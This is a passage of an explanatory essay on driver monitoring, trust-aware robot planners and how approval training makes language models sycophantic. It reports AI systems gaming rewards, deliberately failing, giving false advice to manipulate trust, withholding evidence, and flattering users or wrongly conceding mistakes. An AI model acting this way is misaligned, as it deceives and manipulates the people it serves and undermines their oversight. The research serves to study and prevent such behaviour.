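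Tesla officially requires drivers to supervise both systems throughout. According to the Reuters report *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026), the company says drivers must be "fully attentive" and keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla, the Department of Transportation and NHTSA did not immediately respond to Shepardson's requests for comment on the letter. A driver who sleeps clearly breaches Tesla's instructions, but those instructions are harder to reconcile with a message that recommends the system to someone the car has just classed as drowsy.

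### The case for listening to annoyed drivers

When the state a monitor is meant to detect is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones. Even a fairly accurate monitor may therefore annoy drivers enough that they switch it off, and then it cannot help them.

The effect is easy to calculate if everyone is equally likely to be distracted:

share of distraction caught = detection rate × share of driving with the monitor on

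Suppose a strict monitor detects 80% of distraction, but drivers leave it on for only 60% of their driving. It then catches 48% of all distraction, while a more lenient monitor that detects 60% and stays on for 95% of driving catches 57%. The strict monitor does even worse if the most easily distracted drivers are the ones who switch it off, which is likely because they get the most warnings.

Most owners of cars with Subaru's DriverFocus accept being watched by its camera, which can monitor drivers whether or not they are using automation. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 US owners in September 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Of these, 87% said they had the system on every time or most times they drove, and 4% had turned it off in their profile settings, mainly because it gave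 too many alerts and annoyed them. Among people who used it, 97% had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37% a drowsiness alert. Of all owners surveyed, 70% would want the system again, and 64% of those who drove with it on agreed that it made them a safer driver.

These are owners' own reports, so they cannot show that DriverFocus prevents crashes. The 4% may also matter out of proportion to their number, because a driver like the one who had most of the lockouts in the Autopilot study might be among the first to switch a monitor off. Cox and colleagues make the related point that people who get many alerts probably stand to benefit most.

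Some owners thought DriverFocus had given them false alarms, but Cox and colleagues found that misunderstandings about what should trigger an alert had distorted this impression. For example, a driver who gets a warning after looking at the central screen for several seconds might feel wrongly accused because the screen is part of the car, even though the monitor has worked as intended. A manufacturer that made the monitor less strict in response to every such complaint would remove correct warnings. Cox and colleagues recommend explaining what the system looks for, which would address the annoyance without weakening the monitor.

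Euro NCAP accounts for annoyance in a way that avoids part of this problem. It drives cars on public roads, and the test driver notes irrelevant warnings. If these drives reveal serious problems with driver acceptance and Euro NCAP traces them to a particular feature, such as driver monitoring, it may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. A manufacturer therefore cannot be sure of earning the points with a monitor that passes the track tests but is unbearable in everyday use.

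Customers may complain both about false alarms and about being caught using a phone. A test driver who is watching the road will mostly notice the false alarms, so the test procedure gives manufacturers little reason to make the monitor more lenient about phone use. But the procedure relies on judgement, because it doesn't specify how many irrelevant warnings make a problem serious.

Euro NCAP also checks that the monitor is on at the start of every journey and that a single brief push of a button cannot turn it off. A driver who dislikes it has to repeat the steps on each trip. This discourages people from switching it off in a moment of irritation, though a driver who gets constant false alarms may still do it.

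The argument for leniency is weaker for partial automation. A driver who cannot stand its reminders can steer by hand instead, and the evidence so far gives little reason to think that partial automation is safer. But the company may lose a customer. Tesla charges $99 a month for FSD in the United States and, according to Digital Trends, stopped offering it as a one-time purchase in February 2026, so an irritated owner can cancel. Tesla therefore has a stronger commercial reason to keep FSD's reminders tolerable than to keep drowsiness warnings tolerable in manual driving, where annoying the driver is a greater safety risk.

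One objection is that an irritated driver might cheat the camera instead of giving up the automation, as some owners already do. Another is that if FSD is far safer than human driving, as Tesla claims, drivers who gave it up because of the reminders would be worse off. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA in a June letter that Tesla appears to have used misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD. But even sound statistics would not settle how strict the reminders should be. FSD is a supervised system, so its safety record includes the effect of drivers catching its mistakes and cannot show what would happen if those drivers paid less attention.

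### Bargaining over UN Regulation 171

Regulators' limits also result from negotiation. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), the automation specialist of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) describes how the five-second limit on looking away entered the UN's draft rules for partial automation. EU rules on distraction warnings already allowed 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, and another 1.5 seconds in exceptional circumstances. The drafters simplified this to five seconds in all circumstances. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 54 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds.

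Mütze wanted a limit of 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two, in line with the research on crash risk, but got neither. ETSC did persuade the drafters not to count the dashboard as an area relevant to driving, so a long look at a screen there would trigger a warning even if the screen showed driving information.

Mütze still considered the new rules a clear improvement. The old ones required a car to check only whether the driver was holding the wheel, and allowed it to keep steering for a minute after the driver let go, which is two kilometres at 120 km/h.

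The 2026 amendments, which allow hands-off overtaking on motorways, strengthen monitoring while giving the automation more freedom. ETSC objected in January that the rules put the marketing of new features ahead of safety. The driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does, but has less to do and may have only a split second to intervene when something goes wrong. ETSC also argued that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to act.

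According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, when Norway and China raised doubts about the evidence, the chair of the UN group responsible for the draft reminded delegations that any such regulation should improve safety and invited them all to provide data. The group still sent the amendments forward for a vote, and countries adopted them in June 2026.

Another dispute concerns the previous set of amendments, which is already in force. A draft from April 2026, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow cars not to ask drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. In May, China's expert said this category did not fit his country's road classification, and France's expert said the category was meant only for the newer amendments. Norway's expert asked what the safety benefit would be. The group amended the draft and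 sent it on for a vote in November 2026.

Europe may find it hard to learn whether the relaxed rules are safe, because it has no central agency that collects and investigates crashes involving these systems. ETSC wants the EU to create one, and contrasts Europe with the United States, where manufacturers must report such crashes to NHTSA, which can order recalls. The American system can uncover faults no one anticipated, but only after the cars are on the road. Tesla's recall came more than two years after NHTSA began investigating.

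## Software that learns from takeovers or plans around trust

People at the car company set a driver monitor's limits, but the software that steers the car can learn from drivers more directly. A takeover shows that the driver did not accept what the car was doing, and developers can train the software on it. The takeover then serves as an approval signal, and the driver rates the software as well as supervising it.

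### How a takeover becomes a training signal

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, taught software to drive in a simulator almost entirely through human intervention. A person held a steering wheel and took control whenever the software was about to do something dangerous. The software received no reward for reaching its destination and no penalty for crashing.

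Their method, HACO, has three goals. It gives the person's action a higher value than the action it replaced, encourages the software to try varied actions wherever the person lets it, and keeps down the expected cost of future takeovers. The software pays this cost only at the first moment of each takeover:

cost of a takeover = 1 − cosine similarity between the software's action and the person's

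Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. Here, each arrow combines steering and acceleration. If the software accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the person takes over but does the same thing as the software, the cost is zero. The arrows' lengths don't affect the cost, so it is also zero when the software brakes gently and the person brakes hard.

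When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the software learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. This forced the person to take over, and the person's demonstrations raised the values that the software was learning to increase. With a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover, the car stayed at its starting point. They think this happened because people react late, so a flat penalty can fall on an action that was already correcting the mistake. Neither version reached its destination when it drove alone. They ran each version only once, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it happens.

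With the graded cost, HACO completed 83% of its drives on unfamiliar roads after about 50 minutes of training, during which the person drove a little over a quarter of the time. A conventional method that learned from rewards and penalties did about as well, but its training took a million steps of driving and involved roughly 2,800 collisions and other safety violations, compared with 30,000 steps and 30 violations for HACO.

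Takeovers on public roads are less reliable than an expert's takeovers in a simulator. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production cars that drove under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover. Drivers may step in too late, or when the car's plan was reasonable. Software that copied them exactly would learn to react late or to avoid harmless manoeuvres.

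Ren and colleagues therefore treat the car's recorded path as a bad example if a takeover came within the next six seconds, and build alternatives to it. Some are the driver's correction, moved forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Others are variations on the 32 paths the car's software had planned. A second model, used much like a chatbot's reward model, scores all of them. The best alternative replaces the recorded path in training only if it scores clearly higher, which happened in about a third of the cases they checked.

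The updated software avoided collisions and passed the other automated checks in 81.6% of 587 difficult test scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The figure was 70.9% before the update and 75.3% for software that had copied the drivers directly. The surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements and could not respond to the car, so results on a real road might differ.

This method can learn only from hazards that a driver noticed. Suppose a car passes too close to a cyclist while the driver is reading a message. The driver does not take over, so the car saves no record. If the driver takes over for another reason ten seconds later, the near miss enters the data as an example of normal driving.

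Tesla asks its drivers why they took over. According to Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), version 14.3.2 of FSD offers four reasons: preference, comfort, critical and navigation. When the article appeared, drivers had to choose one. Its writer sometimes takes over to back into a parking space for charging, and selects "preference" although the car has done nothing wrong. The article quotes nothing from Tesla about how the company uses the answers. Tesla may well train FSD on them, but that is an inference from the menu.

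### Two ways to get fewer takeovers

Developers who train on takeovers, or count them as a measure of progress, usually want fewer of them. But the number depends on the driver as well as the car:

expected takeovers = hazards × chance that the driver notices and acts

This leaves out needless takeovers, such as the one for parking. The figures below are invented.

| | Hazards | Chance that the driver notices and acts | Takeovers | Missed hazards |
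|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Safer car | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Less watchful driver | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Safer car and less watchful driver | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |

If a car meets 100 hazards and its driver takes over in 80 of them, halving either the number of hazards or the driver's chance of acting reduces takeovers to 40. The driver misses 10 hazards in the safer car, but a less watchful driver in the original car misses 60.

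The result in the last row can occur without manipulation, because drivers tend to check a reliable machine less, so improving the car can make them less watchful. Takeovers then fall by more than 60%, although the driver misses as many hazards as before. An attention reminder that raised the driver's chance of acting from 80% to 90% would halve the missed hazards, but takeovers would rise to 90 and the car would appear to have got worse.

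Training could push software towards making drivers less watchful only if it penalized takeovers more than missed hazards. The software would also need some action that affects the driver's attention or confidence, such as driving very smoothly for ten minutes or delaying a warning. Training would then have to link that action to fewer takeovers later, which would probably require long and varied experience with drivers. The software would not need a camera pointed at the driver or anything like an intention, because training could reinforce a driving style simply because it tended to precede fewer takeovers.

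HACO meets the condition about penalties, because it penalizes the software for a takeover but not directly for a crash that the person fails to prevent. It counts expected future takeovers as well as the present one. But its supervisor was an expert who kept both hands on the wheel for less than an hour, and the software controlled only steering, acceleration and braking. Ren and colleagues' method learns from stored recordings and corrects paths six seconds long, so it is poorly suited to finding what makes a driver inattentive over ten minutes.

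Neither team reports software that reduced takeovers by making its supervisor less watchful. Both also tested their software with nobody supervising it, so a change in the supervisor cannot explain the improvement. A company that judged an update by takeovers per thousand miles would lack this safeguard.

### Robots that estimate trust

A driver who trusts the car enough may notice a hazard and still let the car handle it. Robotics researchers have built planners that estimate a person's trust and choose actions partly for their effect on that trust. Most of the planners described here use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models decisions when the machine cannot observe everything that matters.

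A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions the machine can take and the observations it can make. It also gives the probability that an action will turn one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for each outcome. Later rewards usually count for slightly less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the machine does not need the full history. Because part of the state is hidden, the planner keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation and looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward. In these studies the person's trust is hidden, and the planner infers it from what the person does.

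In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) applied this to a robot arm clearing a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. A person watched and could stop the robot and pick up an object themselves. The team earned 1 point for each bottle the robot cleared, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass. If the person stepped in, the team scored nothing for that object.

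A planner that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most, and people who did not yet trust the robot tended to stop it. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles, which people let the robot handle even when their trust was low, and left the glass until last. Chen and colleagues tested both planners on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot. With the trust-aware planner, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often with the real robot.

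The robot never dropped anything under either planner, so the whole reduction came from people becoming less likely to step in because of the order in which the robot picked things up. This did no harm because every intervention was unnecessary, but with a clumsier robot, the same order could have made people less likely to step in when they needed to. People's average reported trust did not differ significantly between the planners. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar model for a person who supervises a robot and may take over when trust is low.

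Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team does much better if the person steps in. They also gave the planner the option of failing on purpose and reduced the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The resulting plan starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person stops the robot, trust is probably already low, and the robot carries on normally. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with all three bottles before reaching for the glass, to make the person more likely to step in.

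Deliberately failing with the bottles loses 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the person's chance of saving the glass by at least about 12 percentage points (0.9 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 0.115). Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner lost 1.36 points on average, while one that only maximized trust lost 1.65. No human participant saw the deliberate failures.

The deception serves a reasonable purpose, since the robot is bad at handling glasses and the person becomes rightly wary of letting it pick one up. But the person also wrongly believes that it cannot lift a bottle. The planner deceives only people who seem to trust the robot, and some language models have similarly learned to treat susceptible users differently. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm could not speak. A robot with a screen could warn the person about the glass.

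### Influencing people with information

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues influenced people by changing how much information they saw. In an online game, participants searched 15 buildings, some of which contained gunmen. Before each search, a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

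The robot could show its recommendation alone, with a bar indicating the danger level, or with both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building. The images helped people catch the robot's mistakes but took time to study. The planner estimated trust from whether people followed the advice, and workload from how quickly they answered.

The model that Akash and colleagues fitted to data from 196 people estimates trust in a way that is very close to predicting whether a person will agree with the robot. In the model, a person with high trust has a 98% chance of agreeing, and a person with low trust has a chance of less than 1%. The model assumes an 87% chance that a new participant has high trust. A single refusal reduces this chance to about 13%, if we ignore any change in trust caused by the advice itself.

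In this game, trusting the robot too much wasted time. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice without checking took an average of 9 seconds (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 in heavy armour. The planner therefore tended to show more information when the robot recommended light armour and trust was probably high. When the robot recommended heavy armour, a mistake wasted only four seconds, and the planner tried to increase trust.

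Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the planner, with different weights on accuracy and speed, on 197 people in two further experiments. Always showing the images produced the best decisions, while always showing the recommendation alone was faster. The planner's results fell between the two, so designers could use it to choose a compromise between accuracy and speed.

Participants could judge the robot better when they saw more of its evidence. But the planner could withhold evidence, and Akash and colleagues found that in one situation, showing the least was best for keeping trust high. Their reward was based on correct decisions and quick answers. Rewarding agreement instead could have led the same system to hide the images.

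### A planner that gave false advice

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found manipulation in a simulation of a similar mission, in which a robot scouts 15 sites and recommends whether a person should wear protective gear. They compared two assumptions about people with low trust: that they ignore the robot and use their own judgement ("disuse"), or that they tend to do the opposite of what it recommends ("reverse psychology").

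Suppose trust is 0.2, meaning that the model gives the person a 20% chance of following the advice, and the robot detects a threat. A person who follows reverse psychology will put on the gear 20% of the time if the robot recommends it and 80% of the time if the robot advises against it. A planner that optimizes only for the mission will therefore give the false advice. When the person discovers the threat, the advice looks like a mistake, so trust falls further and the person becomes even easier to steer with false advice.

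At a trust level of 0.5, the person is completely unpredictable, so the planner benefits from moving trust in either direction. Trust falls faster than it rises because a failure counts twice as much as a success. In the model, trust is the total weight of good experiences divided by the total weight of all experiences. If good and bad experiences each have a weight of 50, a correct recommendation adds 10 to the good side and raises trust to 0.55, while a wrong one adds 20 to the bad side and lowers it to 0.42. Even when trust was slightly above 0.5, the planner sometimes chose to lower it.

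The planner did not manipulate the person under the disuse assumption. The robot's sensors provided better information than the person had, so losing the person's trust could only make the mission go worse.

To correct the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for actions that gain trust. The planner then gave honest advice in most situations, even when trust started slightly below the midpoint. The bonus shrank from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last, where the false advice returned. When trust started low, the bonus also raised the average mission penalty for time and injury from 768 to 833, for people who really did follow reverse psychology and with accurate sensors. When trust started high, the difference was negligible.

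These results depend heavily on the assumption about how people respond to advice they distrust. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people use reverse psychology with one another, but did not test whether anyone responds to a robot this way. If the planner manipulates a person on the assumption of reverse psychology and the person actually ignores distrusted advice, the mission goes worse even by the planner's own measure. It scores 809 on average, where lower is better, compared with 711 for a planner with the right assumption.

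Their "trust" bonus is also narrower than its name suggests. In the simulation, the robot earned it when its recommendation matched what was at the site, so the bonus rewarded accurate advice. Rewarding trust itself could have different effects. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which a long explanation worked best for repairing low trust, but denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. The paper announces plans for a policy that uses these findings to manage trust. If that policy could choose denial and its reward depended on trust, it would be rewarded for denying the robot's failures when denial preserved trust.

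### Trading influence against trust

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) treats this conflict more openly. It argues that robots in dangerous places should aim for enough trust for the situation rather than as much as possible. It proposes measuring trust indirectly during a mission and adapting the robot's behaviour to it, while leaving room for people to take responsibility for value judgements.

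*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver, who is another road user and cannot take over the car. If the car always merges politely, drivers learn that it will give way, so they stop letting it in. The controller estimates what the driver expects and can make the car less predictable in response, which tends to make the driver more cautious.

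Thirty people each drove 20 simulated merges against three versions of the software. One was always transparent, one was designed to stay unpredictable, and one switched to unpredictability when its merges were failing or the driver expected it to yield. Median trust, on a seven-point scale, was 5 for the transparent version, 3 for the switching version and 2 for the unpredictable one. The switching version was about as good as the unpredictable one at getting people to yield, and it lost less of their trust. Mun and colleagues also showed that the switching version could run on a real vehicle, in a scaled-down merging test with a person driving a second vehicle.

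The researchers' test with simulated drivers is weaker evidence that unpredictability works, because they programmed those drivers to become cautious when uncertain. The human participants also yielded more, which is stronger evidence.

A system rewarded only for its task can still influence its operator. Chen's robot and Guo's original planner received no reward for gaining people's trust. They influenced people because the person's next action affected the score, and the plan with the best score sometimes included a faked failure or false advice. Adding trust to the reward penalises such behaviour, but the planner will still choose it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, as happened at Guo's last site. Mun and colleagues set the collision penalty so high that the controller in effect discards any plan it rates as too risky. Designers could treat false advice and deliberate failure the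 same way if they can specify in advance what counts as misleading someone.

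## How training on approval produces a model of the person who judges

The robots in those studies estimated trust because engineers had written such an estimate into the planner. A chatbot can acquire an estimate of its user without engineers writing one in, because having one can increase the approval it receives in training.

### Turning choices into a reward

The best-known form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the standard method, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of choice from 1952:

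P(y beats y′) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, y and y′ are the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater prefers y. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for y as an answer to x, and e is about 2.718. P depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

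Suppose a user has made a mistake, answer y agrees with it, answer y′ corrects it, and 60% of raters choose y. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores y higher than y′ by the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.41.

The developers then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × KL(π, π_base)

π is the language model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. π_base is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of ln[π(y | x) ÷ π_base(y | x)] over the new model's answers, and is zero if nothing has changed. The KL term keeps the model near its starting point, so that it does not drift into strange text that happens to score well. β sets the optimisation pressure, and a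 larger β means a smaller penalty for moving away from π_base.

If training worked perfectly, the result would be:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For a model that starts by agreeing with the user's mistake 30% of the time, and a reward gap of 0.41, the formula gives:

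| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The formula is real, although actual training only approximates it, and the figures are invented. The example shows how a modest majority among raters can lead the model to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues work out when training increases agreement with users' mistakes. If every answer either agrees or corrects, then:

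change in share that agrees = p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) ÷ Z

The share of agreeing answers before training is p. The terms m_agree and m_correct are the averages of e^(β × r) over the original model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with β at 1, setting the reward for correction to zero makes m_agree 1.5, m_correct 1 and Z 1.15. The share of agreeing answers then rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1.15, or about nine percentage points, as in the table.

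The factor p × (1 − p) is small when the original model almost never agrees with a mistake. At a pressure of 5, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time rises to 7%, while one that starts at 30% rises to 76%. The risk is therefore fairly low on questions where the original model strongly favors the correct answer, and greatest where it is about equally likely to agree or disagree with the mistake.

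Under weak training pressure, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the person judging them and half correct that person. Every correcting answer gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, and the tenth is charming enough to get 3. The average reward for agreement is only 0.3, and at a pressure of 0.5, training reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. At a pressure of 2, training raises it to 85%. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained version, would wrongly expect strong training to reduce agreement.

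Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias in the reward to the raters' choices. In their computational experiments, they found reward gaps favouring agreement on many prompts, and these gaps changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

The raters' own condition can also bias the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. If a whole shift of raters is tired and starts to prefer short, agreeable answers, their choices will still match one another. Developers who use agreement between raters as a quality check would then keep the biased data, and the reward model would learn from it.

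### Why it pays to know the judge

So far, every user has been the same. In the following example, which uses invented figures, all users have made a mistake, but they react differently to being corrected.

| | Approve an answer that agrees | Approve an answer that corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Support-seekers (half of users) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fact-checkers (half of users) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A model that always agrees gets an average approval of (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.70. One that always corrects gets (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.60. A model that can tell the two groups apart agrees with the support-seekers, corrects the fact-checkers and averages (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.85.

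The guess does not have to be very accurate. If the model classifies a share *a* of each group correctly, its average approval is 0.45 + 0.4 × *a*, which exceeds 0.70, the best result without a guess, when *a* is above 62.5%. A model that is right about four users in five averages 0.77. Training that rewards approval will therefore tend to strengthen any process in the model that sorts users even roughly, provided the text contains some clue to the user's group.

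In this example, the estimate of the user also makes the model more accurate. Without it, the highest-scoring policy is to agree with everybody, so no users hear about their mistakes. With a perfect estimate, the model corrects half of the users, but it never corrects the support-seekers. A model trained for accuracy would have used the same estimate to find a way to tell the support-seekers about their mistakes that they could accept.

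People do seem to differ in this way. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Praise at the start of every answer exasperated some people, and one start-up founder proposed bad ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, but it approved of them. Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought and valued affirmation. Reddit posts cannot show how common each attitude is, or how these people would have rated particular answers.

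In real training, unlike in the example, the rater and the eventual user are usually strangers. But the reward depends on x as well as y, and x contains the user's words. If raters prefer comforting answers when a message sounds upset and blunt ones when it sounds technical, the reward model can learn both patterns. The language model then gets more reward by detecting which kind of message it has received. With a thumbs-up button, the user is also the rater, as in the example.

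This argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that language models can infer things about their users from text, and the second is that approval training determines how they use those inferences. A model could represent its users in detail without approval training, just as it represents French grammar, and could use that representation to explain things more clearly.

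### Finding the user inside the model

In 2024, Yida Chen's group (not the Chen whose robot cleared bottles from a table) built an early tool for viewing a chatbot's model of its user. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes it as a dashboard beside the chat window that shows the chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can change the estimate and see how the answers change. Participants said it gave them more control, and it helped them notice biased answers.

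The dashboard relies on linear probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something they already know, such as the writer's age group. If the probe then works on new text, the activations contain that information.

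Carmakers decide in advance that a driver-monitoring camera will estimate gaze, but researchers have to search a language model to find out what it estimates.

Age and education are fairly stable facts about a person. The work by Cheng and colleagues on the wedding message concerned what a person wants from a particular exchange, which is closer to operator state. They asked models to describe the writers of 500 prompts from each of six collections. Three collections contained personal dilemmas, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used posts whose writers had been in the wrong.

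For the personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. It appeared in 12% to 16% of responses on average across all models. For posts from people in the wrong, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini's. For trivia questions, a common phrase was "seeking confirmation". For a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing, so the models do not describe everyone as needing reassurance.

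Some of these descriptions were good guesses. Annotators compared a model's first, fifth and tenth most probable descriptions without a correct answer for reference. They preferred the first more than 40% of the time, against 33% by chance, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The test was hard because all three descriptions fitted the topic.

Cheng and colleagues then asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine fixed questions, such as whether the user wants emotional support, wants objective information, or is right. They also applied these questions to eight very long conversations in which six people had developed delusions with a chatbot's encouragement. The scores were higher for wanting support and company than for wanting information. In GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores the researchers associated with sycophancy also rose as the conversations went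 on. In Llama-70B, both kinds of score fell, perhaps because it handles long texts less well.

To check whether a model's description of its user is related to how it writes its answers, Cheng and colleagues trained 63 probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. When given a high-scoring and a low-scoring prompt, probes for the larger model identified the high-scoring one 81% to 85% of the time on average. The score for wanting emotional support was the easiest to predict.

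They then used the probes to change the models' behaviour. A probe's weights form a direction v in the space of activations, and the researchers added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

new activations = old activations + α × v

In this method, called steering, a positive α makes the model behave more as if the assumption held, and a negative α makes it do so less. Strengthening the assumptions that the user wanted validation, wanted support or was right made answers more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made answers less validating and slightly less likely to accept a flawed premise. Within the range of α that the researchers used, a separate reward model's scores for overall quality fell by at most about 10%. When the researchers instead steered with probes trained directly on sycophantic answers, quality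 scores sometimes fell by half or more.

Unexpectedly, making the model behave as if the user wanted objectivity produced vaguer answers. The researchers suggest that a less objective model has more opinions and so states them more directly. Steering also did little to stop models from agreeing with false trivia or failing to notice false beliefs about cancer, where the model may not know the right answer. So a model's estimate that the user wants comfort can explain some sycophancy about personal matters, but it explains much less about errors of fact.

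Other work supports this division, at least for some models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained one probe to detect giving in on facts and another to detect giving in on opinions. The probes transferred badly in Llama-3.1-8B, where the one trained on facts ranked opinion cases correctly only 61% of the time, when 50% is chance. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, however, each probe also worked well on the other kind of case.

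Steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour, but the direction may represent more than its label suggests. Cheng and colleagues warn that theirs might capture features of language that merely correlate with an assumption. Buchan (2026) gives an example of this problem in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. He told Llama-3-8B to act as a friend in casual conversation, and it agreed both with users who preferred cats to dogs and with users who preferred the reverse. A steering direction meant to reduce such agreement cut it by 89%, but also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, because the direction partly represented disagreement in general. Bajwa and Poesio add that the best probe for detecting a behaviour is often not the best one for steering it.

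Similar answers can also come from different internal processes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma model to agree with people out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Another model that read only the answers identified the prompted motive just 58% of the time, while probes on the activations separated the three perfectly. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the prompts differed and activations reflect the prompt. Probes were still 97% accurate when only the situation created the pressure, but the situations were also worded differently. Even so, the experiment shows that agreeable text is weak evidence about what produced it.

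Together, these studies are strong evidence that language models contain usable information about what their users want. But all the models in Cheng's study had already been through approval training or something close to it, so the study cannot show whether that training produced the information or the tendency to act on it.

### What raters rewarded in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made raters the main suspected cause of sycophancy. The researchers tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

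All five chatbots had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined a sample of such feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label how each pair differed on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these labels. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

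Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6%. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. But training can amplify a modest effect. If agreement won 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, a pressure of 10 would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 83% under the formula above.

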